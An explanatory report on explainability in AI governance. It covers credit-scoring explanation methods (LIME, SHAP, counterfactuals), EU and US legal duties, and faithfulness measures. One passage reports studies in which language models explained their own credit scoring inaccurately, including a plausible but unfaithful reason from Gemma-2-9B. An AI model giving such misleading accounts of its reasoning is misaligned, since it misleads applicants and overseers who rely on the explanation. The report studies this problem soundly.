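# Explainability as a criterion for governing AI systems: faithful explanations, plausible explanations and the interests behind them

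## What counts as an explanation of an AI system, and three ways to require one

An AI system is explainable if people can account for its outputs in terms they understand. Lawmakers, regulators and ethics codes have made explainability a governance criterion, meaning a test that a regulator, court, buyer or developer applies to decide whether an AI system is fit to use. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, notes that writers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "intelligibility" inconsistently. In the broad sense that covers all three terms, an explanation is a statement about why a system produced a given output or how it works in general.

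In the standard example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan, an automated system refuses her, and she asks why. The bank is the provider of the explanation, and she is its recipient. Several quite different statements could pass for an answer, and which of them the bank can honestly give depends on the kind of system that refused her.

### How a model arrives at a refusal

Older lending software followed rules that people wrote, such as a minimum income, whereas a machine learning system derives its own way of scoring from past cases. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) uses about 396,000 loans that the US lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. Each record contains 21 usable facts about the loan and the borrower, including income, loan amount and the ratio of debt to income, and shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A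 training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its estimated probabilities of repayment fit the known outcomes as well as they can. When a new application arrives, the model runs the same arithmetic on the new facts and returns a probability of, say, 0.60. If the bank lends only above 0.70, it refuses the loan, even though nobody at the bank wrote a rule that covers that applicant's case.

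The bank can print out every number in the model, but the printout explains very little. One of the models in that study, built with a program called LightGBM, was set to add up the results of up to 10,000 small decision trees. Neural networks are even harder to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a very small one trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that govern its behaviour. A large language model has billions. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "refuse applicants with two missed payments", because the behaviour comes from all the weights acting together.

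Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: the scale and character of machine learning, deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and technical illiteracy. Even a ten-line scoring sheet is opaque to an applicant if the bank keeps it confidential or if she cannot follow it. A court can order the bank to hand over the sheet, but disclosing a model made of 10,000 decision trees would not make it understandable.

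### Four answers to the applicant

Suppose the bank does use a scoring sheet, a short list of facts each worth a fixed number of points. It might tell an applicant, "You scored 540 and we lend from 600. Two missed payments last year lowered your score by 80 points." The applicant, or a helper with a little training, can redo the sum. A model simple enough to follow in this way is called interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions. She writes that they supply their own explanations, which match what the model computes.

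There is no agreed threshold for how simple a model must be for people to understand it. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that even a plain weighted sum becomes unreadable once hundreds of inputs contribute to it. LightGBM is a borderline case. AlMarri and colleagues treat it as a transparent baseline, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put models that combine many parts, as LightGBM does, among those that even experts struggle to interpret.

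For a model beyond that border, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common kind, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for its influence on the output. The bank can then tell the applicant, "Your low income counted most against you, and your existing debts came next." LIME and SHAP are the two dominant methods for computing these numbers.

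LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many altered copies of her application and runs each one through the bank's model. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the resulting scores, and the copies most like her real application count most in the fitting. The weights in that sum are the explanation, which describes how the model treats applications close to hers and may be quite wrong about others.

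SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average score, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, records how far each fact moves the score, and averages those movements over every possible order of revealing them. Suppose the average score is 0.80, the applicant's is 0.60, and only income and debts matter. Revealing only her income would lower the expected score to 0.72, and revealing only her debts would lower it to 0.74. If income comes first, it accounts for 0.08 of the drop and debts for the remaining 0.12. If debts come first, they account for 0.06 and income for 0.14. Averaging gives income 0.11 and debts 0.09, which add up to the full drop of 0.20.

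With 21 inputs there are about two million combinations of known and hidden facts, so in practice analysts sample them. AlMarri and colleagues used four random orders, which took roughly 440 runs of the model for each applicant. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has settled what it means to hide an input, only one division of the score satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the model's actual output. But there are several ways to hide an input such as income. Some methods retrain the model without it, some average over other people's values, and some plug in a fixed reference value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that these choices yield different attributions, so two careful analysts can give the applicant different numbers for the same refusal.

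An attribution also leaves out something she would probably like to know, which is how much more income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation supplies it: "We refused you on an income of £30,000; on £45,000 we would have lent." To find such a sentence, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and vary the inputs, searching for the smallest change that produces the other decision. "Smallest" needs a definition, and theirs is

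$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where x is the real application, x′ the altered one, and MAD (the median absolute deviation) measures how widely input k varies among the people in the data. Dividing by it makes pounds of income comparable with numbers of credit cards, and adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few inputs. The definition matters a good deal. With a cruder measure of distance, their search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7.

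One refusal usually has many counterfactual explanations, and some are more useful than others. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, but might have been able to cancel some credit cards if the explanation had mentioned those instead.

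The newest form of answer comes from language models, which can score an application and explain the score in the same reply. Such a self-explanation might read: "Your debts are high in relation to your income, which makes repayment less likely." It is fluent and needs no extra method, but the way a language model produces text does not guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the score. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether each input would push a prediction up, down or neither way, and compared the replies with the directions calculated using SHAP. On loan repayment, the best model matched SHAP on 8 of 12 inputs and the worst on 3, while guessing would match about 4. The test was rough because it asked about inputs in general rather than a particular refusal, and the SHAP results were themselves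 estimates from four random orderings of the inputs. It still shows that a model's account of its scoring can differ from how it actually scores, though not how often this happens in larger models.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the system did, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. In the LendingClub study, the model Gemma-2-9B gave a high debt-to-income ratio as a point against repayment, which any loan officer would accept, but the model's SHAP values at high ratios pointed toward repayment. If SHAP was right, that explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

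### Who asks, and about what

The post-hoc answers above are all local explanations because they explain a single decision, the refusal. A global explanation describes how the system behaves across all cases, such as how much weight it gives to income in general. Good local explanations may not together provide a global one because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, an input that matters a great deal overall may not matter for a particular person, or vice versa. They therefore treat trust in a single prediction and trust in a whole model as separate problems, and for the second they propose showing people a small, varied selection of explained cases.

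Which of the two someone needs depends on how they intend to use it. The applicant wants a local explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for her: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what she could change to succeed next time. One explanation may not serve all three. The £45,000 sentence serves the last aim well, but it gives her little basis for contesting the decision if the bank has misread her payslip or broken the law.

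A developer wants an explanation that helps find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training set, "Posting" occurred almost entirely in the atheism messages. The accuracy figure would not have exposed this fault, but the explanation shows a developer what to repair.

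An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to see patterns over many applicants. A single counterfactual can show that race affected a decision, if the smallest change that wins approval includes a change of race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged cannot rule out an effect of race, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. Wachter and colleagues, who advocate counterfactual explanations, say that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be the better tool for finding systematic bias.

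The public also has to decide whether to trust AI systems, and how much people want explanations varies with the setting. The UK's data protection regulator asked a citizens' jury of 36 people about this. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the jurors thought explanations were more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, where they valued accuracy more than explanation.

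In practice, the developer has been by far the best served of these. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, as a check for their own engineers, and few gave explanations to the people affected by the decisions. Differing interests may be part of the reason. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, observe that a developer looking for faults wants the same thing as whoever supplies the explanation, whereas a bank and an applicant it has refused want different things.

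### Necessary, sufficient, or one piece of evidence

People who say that an AI system "must be explainable" may be making any of three demands.

The strictest way to require an explanation is to make it a necessary condition for using the system. In *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (2018), the House of Lords committee on AI held that any system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life must be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this could delay some uses of deep neural networks. In the loan example, the rule would bar a model that the bank cannot explain, even if it made fewer mistakes than the bank's staff and treated applicants more evenly. Because the rule treats explanation as necessary, a single acceptable system that nobody can explain would refute it.

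To treat explanation as sufficient is to hold that a good explanation makes a system acceptable. The committee did not claim this, and accepting the first demand does not commit anyone to it. But Bordt and colleagues remark that people often praise explainability as a remedy for the risks of opaque systems, which is close to the same view. A system that is well explained and still unacceptable would show that explanation is not sufficient. Górski gives an example of an attribution in which an applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards a bank's refusal. If that figure is exactly right, the explanation is clear and faithful, and it gives a regulator a strong reason to stop the bank from using the system.

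The weakest requirement treats an explanation as one piece of evidence among others. A regulator might consider the bank's explanations together with its error rates, an outside audit and the records of how it built the model. A poor explanation would count against the system without settling the matter. Newman comes close to this view, arguing that explainability may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to be enough without testing, evaluation and accountability. Academics from the University of Edinburgh went further in their evidence to the Lords committee. They thought the decisions of deep learning systems were completely unintelligible, so they proposed licensing critical systems on standardised tests alone, whatever their internal mechanism.

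What the bank must do to meet any of these demands depends on which kind of explanation counts. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals so that a company could explain a decision without disclosing how its model works. The bank might therefore offer the £45,000 sentence and consider the committee's condition met. Rudin would not count most post-hoc methods as explanations. In her view, they approximate a model's predictions without reproducing its reasoning, and would be more accurately called "summaries of predictions".

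## What the law asks for when it requires an explanation

European and American law both give a refused loan applicant a right to some account of the decision. None of the statutes uses the words "faithful" or "plausible", so readers have to infer what each one demands from its wording. Some phrases concern whether the account is true, such as a duty to give the actual reasons. Others concern how easily the applicant can follow it, such as a duty to use plain language. Neither legal system requires the bank to convince her, and an explanation she understands may still seem implausible. For example, she may understand that the bank marked her down for the age of her car and still think that an absurd reason.

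### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

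Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely ended that argument. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role in granting credit, as the blog SmarterArticles (2026) recounts in *The Hollow Explanation*. An agency can therefore no longer avoid the GDPR's rules on such decisions by pointing out that the lender made the final decision.

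In the other judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had told her only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic facts about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency gave her nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request to enforce it.

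The agency's account was probably also untrue. The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge found clear indications that it contradicted the facts. The score disclosed to her showed very good credit, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would have described a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

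An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

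On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so that she can understand it. The judges reached this interpretation partly by comparing translations of "meaningful", which stress usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish. They decided that all these senses apply together. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

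The Court ruled that a company cannot aim only for faithfulness and hand over everything. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but left that for the Vienna court to decide. Such a statement is very close to a counterfactual explanation, for example "on £45,000 we would have lent". These explanations are attractive because they are short and can be exactly true of the model, but they describe very little of the procedure. The Court also held that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, which is what counterfactuals are least suited to.

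CK got less help with checking what the agency told her. The CJEU placed the right to verify her personal data in a different part of Article 15, and its answer does not include the expert's list of comparison scores. But it held that the agency must explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it disclosed.

A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian statute had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. So the law entitles CK to a true statement, but a judge or regulator is much better placed than she is to check whether it is true.

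### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 also gives a consumer who applies for a loan a more specific right. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. According to Górski, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. She can also ask for human intervention, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, according to SmarterArticles.

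The Directive covers more cases than the GDPR because it applies wherever the assessment *involves* automated processing. If a loan officer reads the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and refuses the loan, the applicant still has the right under the Directive. The GDPR right may not apply, because the decision was not fully automated and the score may not have played a determining role.

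The words "clear and comprehensible" in Article 18(8) concern understanding, and the provision has no phrase that corresponds to "actually applied". But it uses the GDPR's word "logic", which the CJEU has interpreted as the procedure the company really used, and a court would probably read it the same way here. A false statement also seems unable to explain the effects of the processing on a decision.

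A faithful explanation could reveal that the lender broke the law. Article 18(3) of the Directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Górski notes that researchers have proposed scoring methods that also use applicants' social networks. A bank that truthfully listed an applicant's online contacts among the factors would probably be admitting a breach.

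### The AI Act

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses that the Act regulates. It also gives one reason for the Act: people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Two of the Act's articles address this problem, for different recipients. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider". The bank that uses the system, and has to answer the applicant, is the "deployer".

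Article 13 concerns what the developer tells the bank. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The words "complete" and "correct" require the instructions to be true, but it is the bank's staff who must be able to understand them, and the article gives the applicant nothing directly.

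Her right comes from *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that score credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements.

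This wording is looser than the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*. A bank could truthfully describe the *role* of a system ("the officer must refuse anyone who scores below 0.70") without telling the applicant anything about how the system produced the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that this would not be enough and that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" also applies to Article 86. It adds that the explanation must tell consumers enough to recognise a breach of the law, since otherwise they cannot use their right to complain.

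The argument makes little practical difference to most borrowers, because Article 86(3) makes the right residual, so it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused by an automated system alone can rely on the GDPR, and one refused by an officer who used a score can rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. Górski therefore concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all. Article 86 should matter more in recruitment. If a manager reads a program's ranking of CVs and then makes a real choice, the GDPR right may not cover that decision, and job applicants have no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive.

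The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amending law had postponed most of the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) delays the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the amendment postponed only Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right applies to "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

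Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to the operators of a high-risk system already in service on that date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and does not significantly redesign it could therefore be exempt from these duties, although it would still have to provide explanations under the GDPR and the Directive.

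### The United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or cite its internal policy.

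The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car, the commentary's own example. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time. An American notice can therefore be accurate and still leave the applicant with little idea of what to change.

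The rule also leaves the lender some choice about which true reasons to give. The commentary allows several ways of selecting them from a scoring sheet, including comparing the applicant's points on each item with the average among people who barely passed or among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If people who barely passed average 45 and 50, her weakest item is income, which is 25 points below average. If all applicants average 40 and 60, her weakest item is payment history, which is 30 points below average. The lender could truthfully give either reason and comply with the rule.

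The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the results. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest item from the bureau's sample checklist if the real reason is something else.

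The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, but lenders no longer have the regulator's interpretation to guide them. A lender that cannot identify its reasons still cannot state them accurately. Researchers can test whether a bank's stated reasons are accurate, but the notice does not give the applicant the means to do so. A Colorado statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

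### How well the available methods fit

To comply, a bank has to turn these legal phrases into a method of explanation, and researchers have given it little help. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber systematically reviewed the academic literature that tries to connect the law with explainable AI. According to SmarterArticles, they found that most of it fails to do so.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) make a more practical attempt in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They suggest that the gap exists because computer scientists usually define an explanation as a technical account of an algorithm, whereas lawyers treat it as a tool for accountability and for protecting rights.

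They first translated the Act into technical properties. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name only factors that really influenced the output, may leave out only irrelevant ones, must stay much the same when the application changes slightly, and must be short. It need not set out the model's full rationale. They therefore find a requirement of faithfulness in Article 86, even though its text mentions only clarity and meaning. They read the Act as requiring the information that developers give to deployers to be reasonably complete, but not brief.

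They then gave ten post-hoc methods marks from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the marks into a score between 0 and 1 for each article. The score for Article 86 is the average of faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP comes first with 0.80, with 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, follows with 0.68. LIME gets only 0.40 because it has 2 out of 5 for faithfulness and 1 out of 5 for stability.

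DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, gets full marks for naming only factors that matter, but 1 out of 5 for stability, because its output changes between runs. This is a problem for anyone who follows the CJEU's hint, since two applicants with identical files could receive different advice.

These scores are a rough guide at best. They come from the authors' reading of the literature, not from tests on a working credit model. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, and the authors then changed all of them. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but that does not test the scores themselves. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness applies only to exact SHAP values, not to the sampled ones that a bank would usually have.

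The averaging is harder to defend. Anchors comes second for Article 86 despite getting the lowest possible mark for stability, a property Sovrano and colleagues classify as mandatory under that article. A court would be unlikely to let a company make up for missing one legal requirement by doing well on another. Sovrano and colleagues do say that a high score does not prove compliance.

BEUC fears that without official guidelines Article 86 will become "a purely formal obligation". Górski makes a similar complaint about technical explanations in general, and also wants lenders to justify their decisions.

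### The firm that must explain may not have the evidence

Whoever owes the explanation can meet these duties only if they know how the system works. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the credit rating, so the phone company that refused her could probably have told her little more than that it was too low. The CJEU had already recognised this problem in SCHUFA, where it treated the score as the decision partly because lenders generally lack the information an applicant needs, so her right would be worth little if she could use it only against them.

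The Consumer Credit Directive puts the duty to explain back on the lender. A bank that buys its scores from an agency must therefore explain a logic that the agency may regard as its main commercial secret. Similarly, under the AI Act, the bank must give the applicant an explanation (Article 86), while the developer prepares the technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. Article 13 is meant to give the bank enough of this information, but it does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, a bank has to get what it needs through its contract with the developer.

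Public bodies can get more information than either the bank or the applicant can. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the developer. Courts and data protection authorities can see material that a company calls a trade secret.

A bank without such powers can still run LIME or a sampled version of SHAP on a model it rents, since these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. The explanation will describe the model as it is on the day of the test. If the developer has updated the model since the refusal and kept no copy of the old version, the bank can no longer use these methods to find out why the applicant was refused.

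## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches what the system did

European and American law both require the explanation given to a refused applicant to be true, but neither provides a way to check it. Researchers have tried to develop tests, and they agree fairly well on what it generally means for an explanation to match a system. But their tests can give opposite rankings of two explanations of the same refusal.

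### Jacovi and Goldberg's definition

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They wrote for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text. These researchers often confused the two concepts.

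An explanation can easily be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from explanations people have written and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its output will sound like human reasons, but nothing in its training ties that output to what the model computed. This matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it.

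People should not rate an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would have to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation. A loan officer who agrees with the explanation "your debts are high" is rating its plausibility. Testers also should not compare explanations with the reasons for a correct decision, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision should reveal the flawed reasoning behind it.

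Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their results would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

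They are just as cautious about models that supposedly explain themselves. Some researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, until later studies cast doubt on this. So a developer who calls a model interpretable still has to prove it. This is easy for a scoring sheet, because anyone can redo the sum.

### The assumptions behind existing tests

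Nobody can work out a complex model's reasoning from its weights and compare it with an explanation, so testers have to check something they can observe. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, if two credit models accept and refuse exactly the same people, a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, a related test is to count how often the rules reproduce the real model's decisions.

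The assumption is doubtful for lending, where one model might rely on income and another on a variable closely correlated with income. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) offers a looser test for groups of models that perform about equally well. The test allows two models to have different explanations if each is more sensitive than the other to the input named in its own explanation.

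According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two applicants with almost identical files and the same result should therefore get almost identical explanations. This test can expose a bad explanation method, but passing it does not show that a method is faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the most stable explanation possible is one that never changes. A bank could therefore pass the test by telling every applicant "your income was too low".

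The *linearity assumption* is that some inputs matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. A feature attribution can be faithful only if this assumption holds. The assumption also suggests testing an attribution by erasing the inputs that supposedly mattered most and seeing whether the decision changes. Credit files often violate independence because several entries may record the same financial trouble.

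### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to find counterexamples and then declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because the outcome is never in doubt. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so there will always be some inputs on which the two part company. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". (Their argument does not affect a complete scoring sheet, which leaves nothing out.)

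They propose measuring faithfulness by degree in two ways. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task but not another, or for some kinds of input but not others. For example, SHAP might describe a bank's model well for salaried applicants but badly for self-employed ones. The bank could then use it for the salaried applicants.

Some evidence suggests that the task matters a good deal. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, SHAP and a simple removal method on 32 datasets of the kind banks hold, with rows of people and columns of facts. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data was and how its values were distributed. A bank would therefore have to show that SHAP is faithful for its own model and applicants, since a regulator learns little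 from a general claim that the method is faithful.

Under a graded standard, the law has to specify how faithful an explanation must be. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, but they left the formal definition to others.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Three of the best-known measures start from a score s(x), which rises with the model's support for the output being explained. For a refused applicant, x is her file and s(x) is the model's rejection score.

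Yeh and colleagues introduced *infidelity*, which applies to feature attributions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_k \phi_k I_k - \Delta\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta = s(x) - s(x - I)$$

The symbol φ stands for the attribution, a list with one number for each input. I is an alteration, a list of the amounts to subtract from each input, so x − I is the altered file. The tester draws alterations at random according to a rule μ. Multiplying each input's attribution by the change in that input and adding the results gives the change in score that the attribution predicts. Δ is the actual change in score. The measure is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the alterations, which is what 𝔼 denotes. Lower values are better, and zero is perfect.

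The other two measures suit explanations that simply name some inputs as important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for passages of text:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

R is the set of inputs that the explanation names, xᴿ is the file with only those inputs, and x^∖R is the file without them. *Sufficiency* is the drop in score when the model gets only the named inputs. The drop should be small if those inputs were enough to produce the result, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in score when the model gets everything except the named inputs. The drop should be large if the result depended on them, so higher is better.

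DeYoung and colleagues could delete words from a film review, but a tester who removes an entry from a credit file usually has to put another value in its place. The choice of value can change the result, as it does for SHAP.

### A refusal on which the measures disagree

Suppose the bank is considering two one-line explanations for a refusal, "missed payments" and "short employment". It runs its model on five versions of the applicant's file.

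| Version of the file | Rejection score |
|---|---|
| Full file | 0.9 |
| Missed payments alone | 0.7 |
| Short employment alone | 0.3 |
| Missed payments removed | 0.8 |
| Short employment removed | 0.7 |

Missed payments has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and short employment has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Lower sufficiency is better, so missed payments is the more faithful explanation by this measure. Missed payments has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and short employment has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so short employment is the more faithful explanation by this measure.

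The reversal occurs because the missed payments overlap with other evidence in the file. She might also have a debt with a collection agency and a high card balance, both of which reflect the same bad year. Missed payments alone can produce a high rejection score, but when the bank removes them, the other entries still provide much of the same information. Short employment is weaker evidence, but no other entry in the file provides the same information.

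*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes an extreme case of such overlap. If a file records one delinquency in two duplicate fields, removing either field loses no information. A tester who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even if the delinquency were the file's only problem.

Infidelity can support either explanation, depending on which alterations the tester chooses. Each input is coded as 1 when present and 0 when removed. If the tester removes one input at a time, the attribution with zero infidelity gives missed payments 0.1 and short employment 0.2, which are the drops in score. If the tester removes everything except one of the two, zero infidelity requires the attributions of the removed inputs to add up to 0.2 when missed payments remain and to 0.6 when short employment remains. Both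 sums include the attributions for the rest of the file, so subtracting one from the other shows that missed payments must get 0.4 more than short employment.

Yeh and colleagues proved something similar about whole methods. If the test makes tiny changes to single inputs, the best possible attribution is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the score responds to each input. If the test removes inputs with a particular weighting, the best possible attribution is the Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. The tester's choice of alterations therefore largely determines which method ranks highest.

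All the arithmetic in the example is correct, but the two measures capture different things about the same model. Which is more useful depends on who is asking. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.75, correcting a mistake about her employment would get this applicant the loan, while correcting one about her payments would not, so she would want to hear about the employment record. An auditor who wants to know how harshly the model treats missed payments by themselves would learn more from the sufficiency test.

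### How much the measures disagree in practice

An invented file shows only that reversals are possible. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this more fully, using a model with four inputs and three candidate explanations. A different explanation ranks first on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding an input never lowers its score.

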